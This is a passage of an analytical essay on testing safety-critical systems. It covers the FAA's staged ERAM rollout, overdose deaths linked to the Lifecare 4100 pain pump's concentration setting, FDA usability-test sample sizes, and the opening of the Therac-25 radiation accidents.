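The DOT Office of Inspector General (2018) counted seven ERAM failures since 2014, two of them serious, and found that the FAA had corrected their causes. The auditors were less satisfied with preparations for future failures. The FAA was not testing its contingency plan every year, and it intended to remove the EBUS backup, which was incompatible with ERAM upgrades, before establishing whether ERAM's two channels would be enough without it. Years earlier, controllers had argued for keeping a backup that did not share ERAM's software, and the FAA had modified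 and kept EBUS. NATCA's *Safety and Technology Department Update* (2016) describes controllers also helping to define and test a backup for flight data. By 2020, auditors considered outages rare but still capable of causing serious disruption, according to AINonline's *FAA To Boost Outage Security of Eram System* (2020).

### A safety measure or a missing test

Staging limited the danger by confining the early faults to two of the 20 centres, at first mostly during quiet hours and with Host as a fallback. The audits report no collision. Hill claimed that no run had led to an operational error or a passenger delay, which is hard to reconcile with the departures held in October 2009. A few years without a collision at two centres is also fairly weak evidence of safety, because collisions are so rare.

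Testing in quiet hours puts fewer aircraft at risk and leaves controllers time to notice a wrong label, but it also hides faults that depend on heavy traffic. *NextGen computer doesn't keep up* (Spence, 2009) reported the union's view that the Salt Lake City test went well until traffic increased. The test also could not show how ERAM would perform at Chicago or Los Angeles. *Progress and Challenges in Developing and Transitioning to the Next Generation Air Transportation System* (Scovel, 2011) warned that sectors there are smaller and more crowded, and that controllers have no time to retype lost data. A fault that was a nuisance at Salt Lake City could be a serious hazard at a busier site. The FAA was therefore wise to pause in 2012 after starting limited use at seven more centres, especially as Seattle had two new critical failures that spring.

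Still, many of the problems found at the first sites could have been found without controlling real flights. By 2012 the Technical Center could run two ERAM systems and three terminal systems together. It could also receive live radar and flight data from working sites, though it was using that connection for terminal systems. Tests like these before acceptance would probably have caught some of the broken hand-offs and faulty connections. They would have helped less with the local habits and patches that had built up around Host, because engineers could hardly have listed them in advance. The FAA needed controllers at their own centres to find those. Staging was a reasonable way to do that, but because the FAA had skipped laboratory tests, staging also had to catch problems those tests could have found.

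The DOT Office of Inspector General recommended that the FAA test complex systems at one or more working centres before acceptance. The FAA replied that its rules already provided for this, and the auditors pointed out that it hadn't happened with ERAM. Under their proposal, faults in live use would appear while the FAA could still refuse the system and before it had taken on the cost of repairs, though the first site would still face some risk.

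Controllers at Salt Lake City and Seattle bore much of the burden through extra work and fatigue, and travellers in their airspace shared the risk without knowing it. The FAA also had to keep Host running longer, at about $1.4 million a month, while the technicians who understood it were retiring. It could not keep Host as a fallback forever, and removed it from the two sites once ERAM was fully operational there. The FAA could easily have told the controllers from the start that they were testing unfinished software.

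## A pain-relief pump: deaths in use and a redesign based on nurses' work

A nurse who made a mistake in setting the Abbott Lifecare 4100, a pump for pain relief after surgery, might see no sign of it, because the display could match the doctor's order while the patient received several times the dose. Controllers at ERAM's first sites, by contrast, could often see that something was wrong because the label on an aircraft didn't match the flight.

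The pump provides patient-controlled analgesia (PCA), in which the patient presses a button and the pump injects a preset dose of an opioid such as morphine into a vein. *PCA Overdose* (Doyle, 2005) describes the usual safeguards. After each dose the pump ignores the button for a lockout period, usually five to ten minutes, and some models also limit the total dose over several hours. Abbott launched the Lifecare 4100 in 1988. The company's account of its pump, *Abbott Addresses Medication Errors Through Advanced PCA Technology* (McLeskey, 2000), reports that by 2000 it accounted for about three-quarters of American PCA use and more than 22 million patients had used it.

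To program the pump, a nurse loaded a syringe of drug and then went through a series of screens to set the drug's concentration, the mode (doses on demand, a continuous flow or both), the size of each dose, the lockout and a four-hour limit. Kim Vicente, an engineer at the University of Toronto, reports in *Human Factors Engineering Can Improve Patient Safety* that a nurse might have to look at as many as 27 screens. He spent years studying this pump and became its best-known critic.

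### The first value on the screen

The pump relied on the nurse to enter the concentration of the drug in the syringe. It divided the ordered dose by that figure to get the volume to inject, so the dose the patient really received was:

ordered dose × (concentration in the syringe ÷ concentration entered)

The pump could run in three configurations. Abbott activated one before shipping, and the hospital's engineers could switch on the other two. *Point-Counterpoint on PCA Pump Safety* (Vicente, 2000) explains that in one of the hospital-activated configurations, the concentration screen started at 0.1 mg/ml. The nurse could accept that value or change it with arrow keys. Syringes commonly contained morphine at 1.0 or 5.0 mg/ml.

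Suppose the order is for 1 mg of morphine and the nurse accepts a concentration of 0.1 mg/ml. The pump calculates that it must inject 10 ml. If the syringe holds 1.0 mg/ml, those 10 ml contain 10 mg, ten times the order. If it holds 5.0 mg/ml, they contain 50 mg.

| Concentration entered | Dose from a 1.0 mg/ml syringe | Dose from a 5.0 mg/ml syringe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mg/ml | 10 times the order | 50 times the order |
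| 0.5 mg/ml | 2 times | 10 times |
| 1.0 mg/ml | correct | 5 times |
| 5.0 mg/ml | one-fifth | correct |

A low starting setting for the drug's concentration is the most dangerous one available, because the pump makes up for a weak drug by injecting more of it. A low starting setting for the dose would be cautious. Vicente called the danger counterintuitive and thought it understandable that the designers had overlooked it at first.

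The factory configuration instead offered four settings in turn, starting with morphine at 1, 5 and 0.5 mg/ml and ending with meperidine, another opioid, at 10 mg/ml. A nurse who accepted the first setting with a 5 mg/ml morphine syringe in the pump would give the patient five times the ordered dose.

That is probably what happened to a 19-year-old woman who had just given birth by Caesarean section. Her anaesthetist ordered 2 mg of morphine per press, a six-minute lockout and a limit of 30 mg in four hours. No 1 mg/ml cassette was available, so the nurse loaded one containing 5 mg/ml. If the nurse left the pump's concentration setting at 1 mg/ml, each press delivered 10 mg. The four-hour limit would not have protected the patient, because the pump would have counted the whole 30 ml cassette as 30 mg, when it held 150 mg.

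A second nurse checked the pump's settings and found the dose, lockout and limit as ordered. She didn't check the concentration, and she had no key to open the pump and read the label on the cassette. Later that evening a nurse recorded that the patient had received 20 mg, but the actual dose was probably about 100 mg. The patient was snoring loudly and the nurse could not rouse her. Her vital signs seemed normal, but half an hour later the patient had no pulse.

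The hospital kept the pump in service afterwards, so no record of its settings survived. The programming error is therefore inferred, mainly from the 23 ml missing from the cassette and the five-to-one ratio between the real and displayed doses. The inference is a good one. Inexperience doesn't explain the error, since the nurse who set the pump said she had programmed it at least 50 times a year since 1996 without any problems.

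In *Programming errors from patient-controlled analgesia*, a set of letters by Lederer, Benzer and colleagues (2003), Jonathan Lamb argued that the nurse's response to a snoring, unrousable patient mattered more than the programming. A faster response might well have saved her, but three safeguards (the lockout, the limit and the second nurse's check) had already failed to prevent the overdose.

### How many deaths

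Vicente and his colleagues searched FDA's incident database and published work for other deaths from programming errors on this pump. They found between five and eight, all involving the drug concentration. The exact number is uncertain because some anonymous reports might describe the same patients.

Hospitals report only a small fraction of the harm that devices and drugs do. Earlier studies had put the fraction at anywhere from 1.2% to 7.7%, so the team divided the lowest count by the highest rate and the highest count by the lowest rate:

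5 ÷ 0.077 ≈ 65 deaths

8 ÷ 0.012 ≈ 667 deaths

Across Abbott's 22 million patients, that is a risk of death between 1 in 338,800 and 1 in 33,000. The upper figure depends heavily on the assumption that hospitals report deaths as rarely as adverse events in general. Deaths are harder to ignore than minor events such as rashes, so hospitals may report them more often, which would make the true number of deaths lower. The number could also be higher, because the database covered only the United States, while hospitals elsewhere also used the pump, and an overdose in a sick patient can be mistaken for a natural death. The range is best read as showing that a handful of reports is compatible with dozens of deaths or more.

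It also explains how Abbott and its critics could both cite the record. Even at the worst of these rates, a hospital with a thousand PCA patients a year would average one such death every 33 years, so its nurses would have good reason to think the pump was safe.

### The Toronto redesign

Vicente's group had chosen the Lifecare 4100 in 1992, before it knew of any deaths, as a test case to show what human factors engineering could do for medical devices in general. The group, which included Laura Lin and John Doyle, an anaesthetist and biomedical engineer, tried the pump's functions on the bench and watched people use it in hospital. They also carried out a cognitive task analysis, which breaks a job into steps and identifies what the person must know and decide at each one. Lin also studied incident reports.

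The new design needed at most 12 screens, compared with up to 27 in the old one. It showed an overview of the programming sequence, marked the nurse's current position, gave clearer feedback after each command, and made mistakes easier to undo.

In the first experiment, twelve student nurses carried out six programming tasks on a computer simulation of the old interface and six on a prototype of the new one. They worked faster, reported less mental workload and made fewer errors with the new interface. The evidence on errors was the weakest of the three. The difference was significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, but would narrowly have missed significance in a two-sided test, which allows for the possibility that the new design was worse.

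In a second experiment, twelve experienced nurses worked faster and made fewer errors with the new design than with the existing pump, even though they had used the existing pump for more than five years on average and the new design for only half an hour. They made some concentration errors on the old pump but none on the new one. Vicente concluded that negligence could not be the cause, because a change of design would then have made no difference. That goes a little far, since a better design can also protect careless people, but the result does show that the old interface contributed to the errors.

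Both experiments took place without the interruptions of a hospital ward. Ginsburg (2004) included them in *Interruptions*, a thesis that Vicente supervised. Ginsburg first watched ten recovery-room nurses for 25 hours. They dealt with every interruption immediately, and the most common interruption was a question from a colleague. In the laboratory, eleven nursing students and seven experienced nurses then programmed both interfaces, six times each. In half of the trials, Ginsburg played a colleague and asked about a patient's chart after every six seconds of programming, which is more often than nurses were interrupted on the real ward.

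| | Errors, old interface | Left uncorrected | Errors, new interface | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 students | 7 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 7 experienced nurses | 2 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

The students still took over one and a half times as long with the old interface as with the new one. But all five uncorrected errors occurred on the new one, during interrupted trials. The new design ended with a summary of the settings, which appeared automatically and vanished after a few seconds. This saved time when nobody interrupted. If someone asked a question at that moment, the summary was gone when the nurse looked back, and the nurse sometimes forgot to call it up again. Ginsburg recommended keeping it on the screen until the nurse pressed a button to confirm it.

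The numbers are small, and one nurse made several of the errors while trying to correct earlier ones. Even so, the thesis is a useful warning about prototype tests. The Toronto group had analysed the work carefully and tested its design on two groups of nurses, but a hazard the group had introduced appeared only when the test included interruptions.

Ginsburg also observed the older hazard. One experienced nurse, working without interruptions on the old interface, twice accepted the 1 mg/ml setting the pump offered when the orders called for 2 and 1.5 mg/ml. She noticed both errors when she reviewed the settings.

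### The argument of 2000

Vicente's article about the 0.1 mg/ml starting value appeared in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, which Abbott helped to fund. Defenders of the pump had argued that nurses had to look at the concentration because choosing it required an active decision. Vicente replied that pressing a button does not prove that anyone has read the screen. Nurses who do a task every day can do it without thinking about each step, and even attentive, well-trained people occasionally make mistakes. Designers should therefore make likely mistakes harmless where possible.

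The same issue carried a reply by Andre (2000), *Human Factors Consultant Rebuts PCA Pump Danger Charges*, written at Abbott's request. Anthony Andre accepted Vicente's view of human error but used it to dispute the proposed diagnosis, arguing that if nurses sometimes accept a wrong number without thinking, they will also sometimes enter one. ECRI, a non-profit organisation that evaluates medical devices, had described two cases in which a clinician entered a concentration ten times too low. Andre thought these were typing slips, such as 0.5 for 5.0, which no starting value could prevent.

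Andre's second argument, which is harder to answer, is that reversing the order of the pump's concentration settings to prevent rare overdoses could cause many more. In the factory configuration, a nurse with a 5 mg/ml syringe had learned to reject the first setting and accept the second. If Abbott put the higher concentration first, a nurse following that habit would reject the correct setting and accept 1 mg/ml. Psychologists call this negative transfer, and the Toronto group's own experiments had found such errors on the new interface. Andre also objected to treating the pump as the only cause, and noted that only one of ECRI's six recommendations concerned the interface.

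Abbott took a similar position. McLeskey wrote that simple software fixes might increase errors among the many people who used the pump safely. Instead, the company had begun work in 1996 on a new pump, due in 2001, that would read the drug and its concentration from a bar code on Abbott's prefilled syringes.

Vicente replied in *Patients Perceived Still at Risk with PCA Pumps* (2000) that he had not proposed reversing the order or any other quick fix, and that Andre had failed to mention earlier paid work for Abbott. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which collects reports of drug errors, had first published a warning about the pump in 1996. Four years later, to Vicente's knowledge, Abbott had neither recalled the pump nor warned hospitals in writing how the deaths were happening. Nearly 4,000 American hospitals were still using it.

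Both sides relied on the same few incident reports. Doyle attributes at least two of the three deaths that ECRI described to the starting value, whereas Andre saw misplaced decimal points. A tenfold error fits either explanation. The death of the 19-year-old is harder to explain as a decimal error, since moving the point does not turn 5 into 1. But the nurse may have set the concentration that her hospital normally used, so a pump with no starting value might not have saved that patient.

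Andre was right that reordering the list in pumps already on the wards would have been reckless without a trial. His argument is much weaker against starting the pump at a value the nurse cannot accept, such as zero, or at the top of the range. A nurse who accepts 10 mg/ml with a 1 mg/ml syringe gives a tenth of the dose, and a patient in pain will complain, whereas a patient given ten times the dose falls asleep. Andre also called it almost impossible for a manufacturer to design the error away, but in the same issue Abbott announced a pump intended to remove the step where the error occurs. Neither negative transfer nor doubts about the exact cause gave Abbott a reason to withhold a warning letter from hospitals.

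### Before and after new pumps

Three Canadian hospitals later changed their pumps and made many other changes. Paul, Bertram, Antoni and colleagues (2010), in *Impact of a Comprehensive Safety Initiative on Patient-controlled Analgesia Errors*, reviewed all critical incident reports from January 2002 to February 2009, a period in which 25,198 patients used PCA. They found 62 errors, including 21 in programming, 10 of which involved entering the wrong concentration. About a third of the 62 errors affected the patient.

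In February 2006, after several critical incidents, the hospitals brought in new pumps. At the same time they introduced preprinted orders, education for nurses and patients, an independent check by a second person, and a formal handover between nurses. Afterwards the odds of any PCA error were 0.28 times what they had been, and the odds of a programming error were 0.05 times. (The study's abstract also states that all the errors came before the changes, which cannot be right if the odds afterwards were above zero.)

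Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* reports that about half of the patients came before the changes and half after, so the odds can be converted to rough counts. Programming errors fell from about 20 to 1, and all other errors from about 28 to 13. Education, new paperwork and greater attention to safety would probably reduce both kinds, so the much steeper fall in programming errors suggests that a change aimed at programming contributed. That change could equally be the new pumps or the second person's check, which the hospitals introduced at the same time.

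No hospital in the study adopted the new procedures while keeping its old pumps, so the effect of the new pumps is hard to separate from that of the procedures. The counts also depend on staff reports, which miss any overdose that nobody traces to the pump. The study is good evidence that hospitals can prevent most reported programming errors. It provides little evidence about how much the pump's design contributed, and none about the starting value in particular.

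Programming errors continued elsewhere. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* describes a later study of 82,698 young surgical patients, 0.19% of whom experienced device-related errors. Electronic programmable pumps had the highest rate of these errors.

### When a nurse's trial could have exposed the starting value

McLeskey describes improvements that Abbott made over the years, such as colour-coded labels and prefilled syringes, but mentions no trials with nurses before the 1988 launch. Abbott may have run some, but this account doesn't show how early such a trial could have worked.

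Consulting nurses in a planning meeting would probably not have revealed the hazard. A nurse who heard that the concentration screen would start at its lowest value might well have approved, for the same reason the designers chose it. To find the hazard on paper, someone would have had to ask what would happen if a nurse pressed "enter" without changing the value, and then calculate the resulting dose, which an engineer could have done without a nurse.

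A nurse could first have tested the design usefully when the developers had a working version of the programming screens, even a computer simulation. The developers would have needed to give the nurse an order sheet and a syringe, watch which value the nurse accepted, and compare it with the label. They would have been looking for wrong settings, which are far more common than deaths. In Ginsburg's experiment, one nurse in seven accepted the wrong setting, though a sample that small gives only a rough idea of how many nurses a reliable test needs.

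Several reasonable-looking trials would still have missed the problem. A test of the factory configuration would not have shown the 0.1 mg/ml screen, which appeared only after a hospital's engineers had changed the setup. A test that used only 1 mg/ml morphine would not have shown what happened when the usual syringe ran out. The nurses would also have needed enough practice to press keys from habit, because first-time users in a quiet room tend to read each screen. Interviews alone would not have been enough, because a nurse who had accepted the wrong concentration would have thought the pump was set correctly.

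The developers would also have had to recognise the importance of what they saw. The Toronto group studied this pump for years and showed that nurses made errors on it, but learned of the deaths only after publishing its first redesign. An observer who counts a wrong concentration the same way as a wasted keystroke can easily miss that the wrong concentration is the error that kills patients.

By 2000, nurses knew the pump's sequence by heart, which was Andre's best objection to changing the design. A change at the prototype stage would have avoided this objection because no nurse had learned the sequence yet. FDA received the report of the earliest death on the team's list in October 1995, seven years after the launch. When Vicente and Andre were arguing about the cause, Abbott's replacement was a year away.

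## How many nurses a pre-market pump test needs

If one nurse in seven accepts a wrong concentration on the Lifecare 4100, as in Ginsburg's small experiment, a trial with five nurses has about a 54% chance of showing the error at least once. Using fifteen nurses raises that chance to about 90%.

### The rules for each kind of test

FDA leaves formative tests largely to the manufacturer. A company can ask participants to think aloud as they work, and it can recruit its own employees, though FDA warns that they may know the device too well or be reluctant to criticise it. Slides from the National Academies' Board on Human-Systems Integration give the usual size of a formative test as five to eight people from each distinct user group.

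The conditions for a validation test are much stricter. Even the labels and instructions must be final, and the test must cover every "critical task", FDA's term for one where a mistake could cause serious harm. The manufacturer's employees may take part only in the rare cases where they are the only users. Participants may not think aloud, because nurses don't do that at work. The training must resemble what real users would get, and between an hour and several days must pass before the test, so that people have a chance to forget. FDA's minimum is 15 participants per user group, so a pump for both hospital nurses and patients at home needs at least 30.

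According to the National Academies slides, FDA does not accept a pass mark such as "90% of new users will program the pump within five minutes", because manufacturers had used such targets to claim success without explaining the remaining failures. The manufacturer must instead find the cause of each serious error and either remove it or show that no practical change would reduce the risk further. It can rely on a warning or more training only if it tests whether that works. This makes sense because a sample of 15 can show that an error is possible but is far too small to measure how often it happens.

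A second guidance, which FDA finalised in May 2026, covers which results a manufacturer should send to the agency. At a public briefing on FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), staff described an implanted infusion pump that a doctor programs from outside the body. If the manufacturer enlarges the drug reservoir but doesn't change the programming, a written rationale is enough. If it replaces the programmer's monochrome screen with a colour touchscreen and new icons, FDA expects a new validation study, because the interface is complex, the change affects critical tasks and the device has a history of use errors. A new blood lancet doesn't need a validation study, even though it involves critical tasks, because the design is simple and familiar.

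The manufacturer makes this judgement first, and FDA may disagree. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, asks whether a company could skip a new study of a complicated device if similar interfaces have a record of safe use. Lenz still advises companies to have test results ready, since reviewers tend to ask for them. FDA staff stressed that the new categories determine what a company submits, not how it should test. When the agency revised its 2016 guidance in August 2026, it changed definitions and paperwork. Research Collective, a consultancy, lists no changes to the number of participants.

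### Where the five-user rule comes from

Many studies use small samples on the grounds that five to eight participants find 80% to 90% of usability problems and that further participants add little. FDA's appendix on sample size cites Virzi (1992) and Nielsen (1993) for such estimates, which rest on the simplifying assumptions behind the usual formula for detection probability.

The rule assumes that each problem is common enough to affect about one person in four. Under the formula, five people find 80% of the problems if each affects a little over one person in four, and eight people find 90% if each affects one in four. The rule may therefore be right for a menu that confuses a quarter of the people who open it, but it is wrong for a pump setting that misleads one nurse in thirty.

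As OpenRegulatory, another consultancy, points out, Nielsen also wanted many small tests, as many as the developer could afford, rather than a single test with five people. Three rounds of five nurses are as likely as one round of fifteen to reveal a problem that was there from the start. Running separate rounds lets the developer fix what the first five nurses find and have the next five try the repair, but only the last five try the last repair. Repairs can introduce hazards, such as the vanishing summary screen in the Toronto group's redesigned pump, so somebody still has to test the finished design.

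The best test of the rule in FDA's appendix is a study by Faulkner (2003), who had 60 people with varied computer experience use the same software. Faulkner then took 100 smaller samples of the results and measured what share of the known problems appeared in each.

| People in the sample | Average share found | Share found by the worst sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
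| 20 | 98% | 95% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

On average, groups of five people found as many problems as the rule predicts. But a developer runs only one test, and an unlucky group of five missed almost half the problems. FDA chose 15 largely because even the worst group of that size found 90% of them.

That is a reasonable basis for a minimum, but it does not mean that 15 nurses will find 90% of the dangers in a pump. Faulkner studied software, not a medical device, and counted only problems that at least one of the 60 people encountered. A problem that affects one person in a hundred has a 55% chance of affecting none of the 60, and then it is not counted. A confusing label would also count as much as a fatal overdose in these percentages.

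### Why an average misleads

Suppose that half the problems in a pump each affect 30% of nurses and the other half each affect 3%. The average is 16.5%. A developer who puts that average into the formula would expect 15 nurses to find about 93% of the problems. They would actually find nearly all the common ones and about 37% of the rare ones, or 68% overall.

| Nurses | Common problems found | Rare problems found | All problems found | Forecast from the average |
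|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 14% | 49% | 59% |
| 15 | over 99% | 37% | 68% | 93% |
| 30 | over 99% | 60% | 80% | over 99% |
| 100 | over 99% | 95% | 98% | over 99% |

Extra nurses keep finding the common problems that the first few have already found. The forecast doesn't account for this because it uses an average, which treats every problem as moderately easy to find.

A real developer would do even worse, because nobody knows the true average and the natural way to estimate it is from the problems the test has revealed, which are mostly the common ones. In this example, the estimate after 15 nurses would be about 24%. The formula would then put the share of problems found at 98%, and the developer would seem to have good evidence for stopping when a third of the problems were still in the pump.

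Faulkner's figures show the same pattern in real data. If five people find 86% of the problems and every problem is equally easy to find, 15 people should miss about 0.3%. The real samples of 15 missed about 3% on average, ten times as many.

How many nurses are enough depends partly on what a missed error would cost. *The Optimal Sample Size for Usability Testing, From the Manufacturer’s Perspective* weighs the expected loss from undetected errors against the cost of another participant to find the sample size that best serves the manufacturer's own interest. Applied to a needle-free adrenaline injector, the method gave an optimal sample of 100 after the first 20 people.

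A hundred nurses is a lot to recruit for every design, and even that many may not be representative if they all come from one hospital, since they may share the same training and habits. *Quantitative and Efficient Usability Testing in High Risk System Development* (Vos, 2011), a thesis that tested a prototype infusion pump, treats the diversity of user groups as part of the problem. In *Bringing usability testing to the front lines*, Nyarko, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a practical way to recruit a varied sample. They set up four testing stations at a national conference in New Orleans and recruited critical-care nurses from many states and hospitals, each of whom already knew one of the four pumps on trial.

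### Twelve nurses and a pump they liked

A recent test from China shows what a small sample can find, and how little of that the nurses may mention. In *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 12 nurses from two hospitals in Tianjin, citing the five-to-eight rule. The nurses had used infusion pumps before and were trained on this one, the SLGO SP-200. In a laboratory arranged as an intensive care unit, each wore a head-mounted camera and did 12 tasks, from clamping the pump to its stand to programming infusions and dealing with alarms. A researcher set off two of the alarms without warning, by putting an air bubble in the line and by unplugging the pump. The nurses also looked up seven facts in the manual.

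The observers recorded 36 operation failures, 9 near-misses and 79 operations that succeeded with difficulty. Afterwards the nurses generally described the pump as user-friendly. They reported a low mental workload and thought they were unlikely to make programming errors with it.

Not all the failures were dangerous. Running out of time or leaving out a step counted as a failure, and 13 of the 36 failures happened while nurses were attaching the clamp and handle. Those 13 also explain some of the gap between what the nurses did and what they said, because none of the six questions on ease of use was about the clamp.

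The programming failures are harder to dismiss. Nine occurred when nurses had to clear air from the line and start an infusion at 50 drops a minute, and nine more when they had to deliver 58 ml over an hour. Some nurses did not understand the on-screen terms in the second task. The questionnaire asked directly about programming, but the nurses still thought errors were unlikely.

Wan and colleagues also report that the nurses completed every task within three minutes, but this is true only of the average times. About a quarter of the nurses took longer on three of the tasks, including both of those programming tasks. A manufacturer that read only the ratings and average times would have seen little reason to change the screen.

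Such a gap can have ordinary causes. Some nurses may not notice their errors, and those who struggle may blame their own inexperience. Nurses may also be polite about a device to the researchers who have just trained them on it. Their preference for a new design can also be a poor guide to how much safer it is. In *Combining situated Cognitive Engineering with a novel testing method*, Schnittker, Schmettow and colleagues had 25 nurses compare a new pump interface with an existing one. According to IVTEAM's summary of the results, *Case study comparing two intravenous infusion pump interfaces*, tasks took 42% less time with the new interface and nurses strongly preferred it, but errors fell by only 18%.

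### What a hospital found before and after installation

Hospitals can also test a pump before they use it, though few seem to. *A review of human factors and infusion pumps* (Herrero, Cano and colleagues, 2025) searched for accounts of hospitals that had used human factors evaluations to choose pumps, and found five studies among 233 articles. The choice can matter, since among more than 30,000 pumps in American veterans' hospitals, those from one of four manufacturers had five times as many use errors as the others.

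The University of Wisconsin Hospital examined its new smart pumps after buying them but before using them on the wards. Smart pumps hold a library of drugs and warn the nurse if a dose falls outside set limits. *Medication Error Reduction, Technologies, and Human Factors Final Report* (Carayon and Wetterneck, 2006) describes how a team of 22 people, including nurses, pharmacists, anaesthetists and engineers, went through each step of giving a drug with the pump and listed how it could fail. The team spent about 600 person-hours on this and found more than 200 possible failures.

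The hospital delayed introducing the pumps by a month to act on the list. It trained and assessed every user, standardised drug concentrations, and made the labels on drug bags match the pump's library. These were mostly changes to the hospital's own procedures, which are what a buyer can control at that stage. The analysis's effect on patients is uncertain because there was no comparison with a similar hospital that went without it.

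The team had suspected that badly seated tubing might allow free flow, in which the drug runs into the patient uncontrolled, but they could not make this happen until after installation, when it occurred. The hospital ran usability tests, with 13 nurses and anaesthesia staff, only after the manufacturer had redesigned the part.

The testers told the 13 participants to load the tubing wrongly on purpose. With so few people, waiting for accidental misloads would probably not have been enough. In 16 misloads of the redesigned pump, the drug ran freely three times, and four times it dripped and then gushed without any alarm. The manufacturer redesigned the part again. In the second round, this kind of misload caused one free flow, and an alarm sounded immediately. Tubing trapped under an inner plate could still cause free flow, sometimes without an alarm. The hospital converted all its pumps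 to the final version.

The participants' opinions alone would not have led to this finding. When a misload produced what looked like normal flow, staff assumed they had loaded the tubing correctly and were surprised to learn that the patient would probably have received too little. In the final questionnaire, they rated the original and final pumps as performing equally well, although they thought the final one contributed to safer care.

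Developers can learn more from a small sample of nurses by staging the mistakes they already suspect, such as a misloaded pump, and seeing whether the device protects the patient. They need large numbers of nurses mainly to find mistakes that nobody has thought of.

### Whether validation comes too late

One objection to the whole system is that the test that appears to be compulsory comes too late in development. By then the launch is probably planned and any serious change would require a retest, so the company has a strong incentive to blame errors on the nurse. A few nurses trying a mock-up screen would very likely have found the confusing terms on the Tianjin pump earlier, when the wording would have been very easy to change.

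The reply is that most of the benefit of a validation test comes before it takes place, because a company that knows it must pass has a strong reason to find problems earlier. FDA strengthens that reason by expecting the final report to describe the formative tests and what the manufacturer changed because of them. It also treats serious errors in validation as a sign that the earlier work may have been inadequate.

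The reply is mostly right about incentives, but it assumes that the final test is hard to pass. A company that wants only to pass has no reason to invite more than 15 nurses, since each extra nurse may make an error that the company will have to explain. It may also prefer easy scenarios. FDA limits this by insisting on realistic conditions and offering to review test plans in advance, but its reviewers can't ask for a scenario that nobody has thought of.

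The duty also does little for pumps already in use. According to Nyarko and colleagues, the two newest pumps in their trial were developed under the latest FDA human factors guidance, with touchscreens and simpler set-up. The other two, built on an older design, make up roughly 80% to 85% of the smart pumps in American acute care. A manufacturer modifying an existing device can sometimes submit a rationale instead of a new validation test. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*, reports that the rationale must include objective evidence that the existing protections still work.

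The final test is worth requiring because it checks the last round of changes and because the prospect of failing it gives manufacturers a reason to fix problems beforehand. The design itself has to be improved during the formative rounds, where five nurses at a time may well be enough to find the common problems.

Both kinds of test are usually short, and practice changes how people use a device. Partly for this reason, *Combining situated Cognitive Engineering* had each nurse repeat eight critical tasks three times. *An extended protocol for usability validation of medical devices* found that the benefit of practice varied between designs. Three repetitions are still far fewer than a nurse would do in months on a ward. During the first eight months at Wisconsin, staff overrode 89% of the pumps' 11,825 alerts. Many of those overrides may have been correct, because some patients need unusual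 doses, but an hour in a laboratory cannot show how a nurse responds to a warning she has already dismissed many times.

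## Therac-25: a radiotherapy fault that appeared only with practised operators

Short tests with newly trained users can also miss faults that depend on how fast the user works. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, had a software fault that could appear when an operator corrected a typing mistake within about eight seconds, a speed that takes practice to reach.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, had the commercial version of the Therac-25 ready in late 1982 and installed eleven machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and three died as a result. There was no official investigation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from court testimony, letters and regulators' files, which contain little about how AECL developed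 the software.

### Two beams and one turntable

The machine had two treatment modes. For tumours near the skin it used an electron beam, which magnets spread to a safe strength. For deeper tumours it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a target that converted the electrons into X-rays. A cone-shaped filter then evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of their strength. The equipment for each mode sat on a turntable, which rotated the right set into the beam's path. In a third position, a mirror and a light showed the operator where the beam would land, and the beam was supposed to stay off.

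Any such machine is dangerous if the strong beam fires while the target and filter are out of the way. On the older Therac-20, which AECL built with the French company CGR, separate circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this whatever the computer did. On the Therac-25, AECL moved many of these checks into software. A single programmer had written the software over several years, partly by adapting code from earlier machines. AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without explaining the figure.

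Before AECL installed the first machine, operators complained that entering a treatment at the console took too long, so AECL let them copy existing values by pressing the return key. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, calls it unrealistic to have assumed that operators would check each value carefully before pressing return. AECL acted promptly on this early feedback, but the change saved time by weakening a check, and it also made very fast corrections possible.

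### Eight seconds at Tyler

On 21 March 1986 a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment, 180 rads of electrons to his upper back. A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a typical treatment is about 200 rads. The centre had used its Therac-25 for two years and treated more than 500 patients with it. The operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She noticed, moved the cursor up, changed the letter and pressed return several times to keep the other values. The screen showed "verified" and "beam ready", and she pressed B to start the beam.

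Several software routines were running at once and sharing data:

1. After she entered X-ray mode, one routine chose settings for the strong beam and began adjusting a series of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
2. This routine was supposed to watch for edits while it waited. Because of a programming error, it stopped watching after the first magnet.
3. The operator changed the mode and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds. The screen showed the new mode, but the beam settings stayed the same.
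4. Another routine read the new mode and moved the turntable to the electron position. The software apparently had no check that the turntable and the beam settings agreed.

The strong beam therefore fired without the target or filter. AECL gave this explanation to the FDA, and Leveson and Turner warn that it leaves some questions open.

The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause". It reported a dose of 6 units, out of the 202 the operator had ordered, because the radiation had overwhelmed the detector. She pressed P to proceed, as she normally did after a pause. The patient had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back and was getting up when the second burst hit his arm. Neither the video link nor the intercom was working that day, so the operator didn't know he was hurt until he pounded on the door. He died five months later. Simulations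 later suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads.

Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction. An independent firm found no electrical fault, and the centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same mistake, corrected it the same way, and saw Malfunction 54 again. Her patient, who had skin cancer on the side of his face, died within three weeks.

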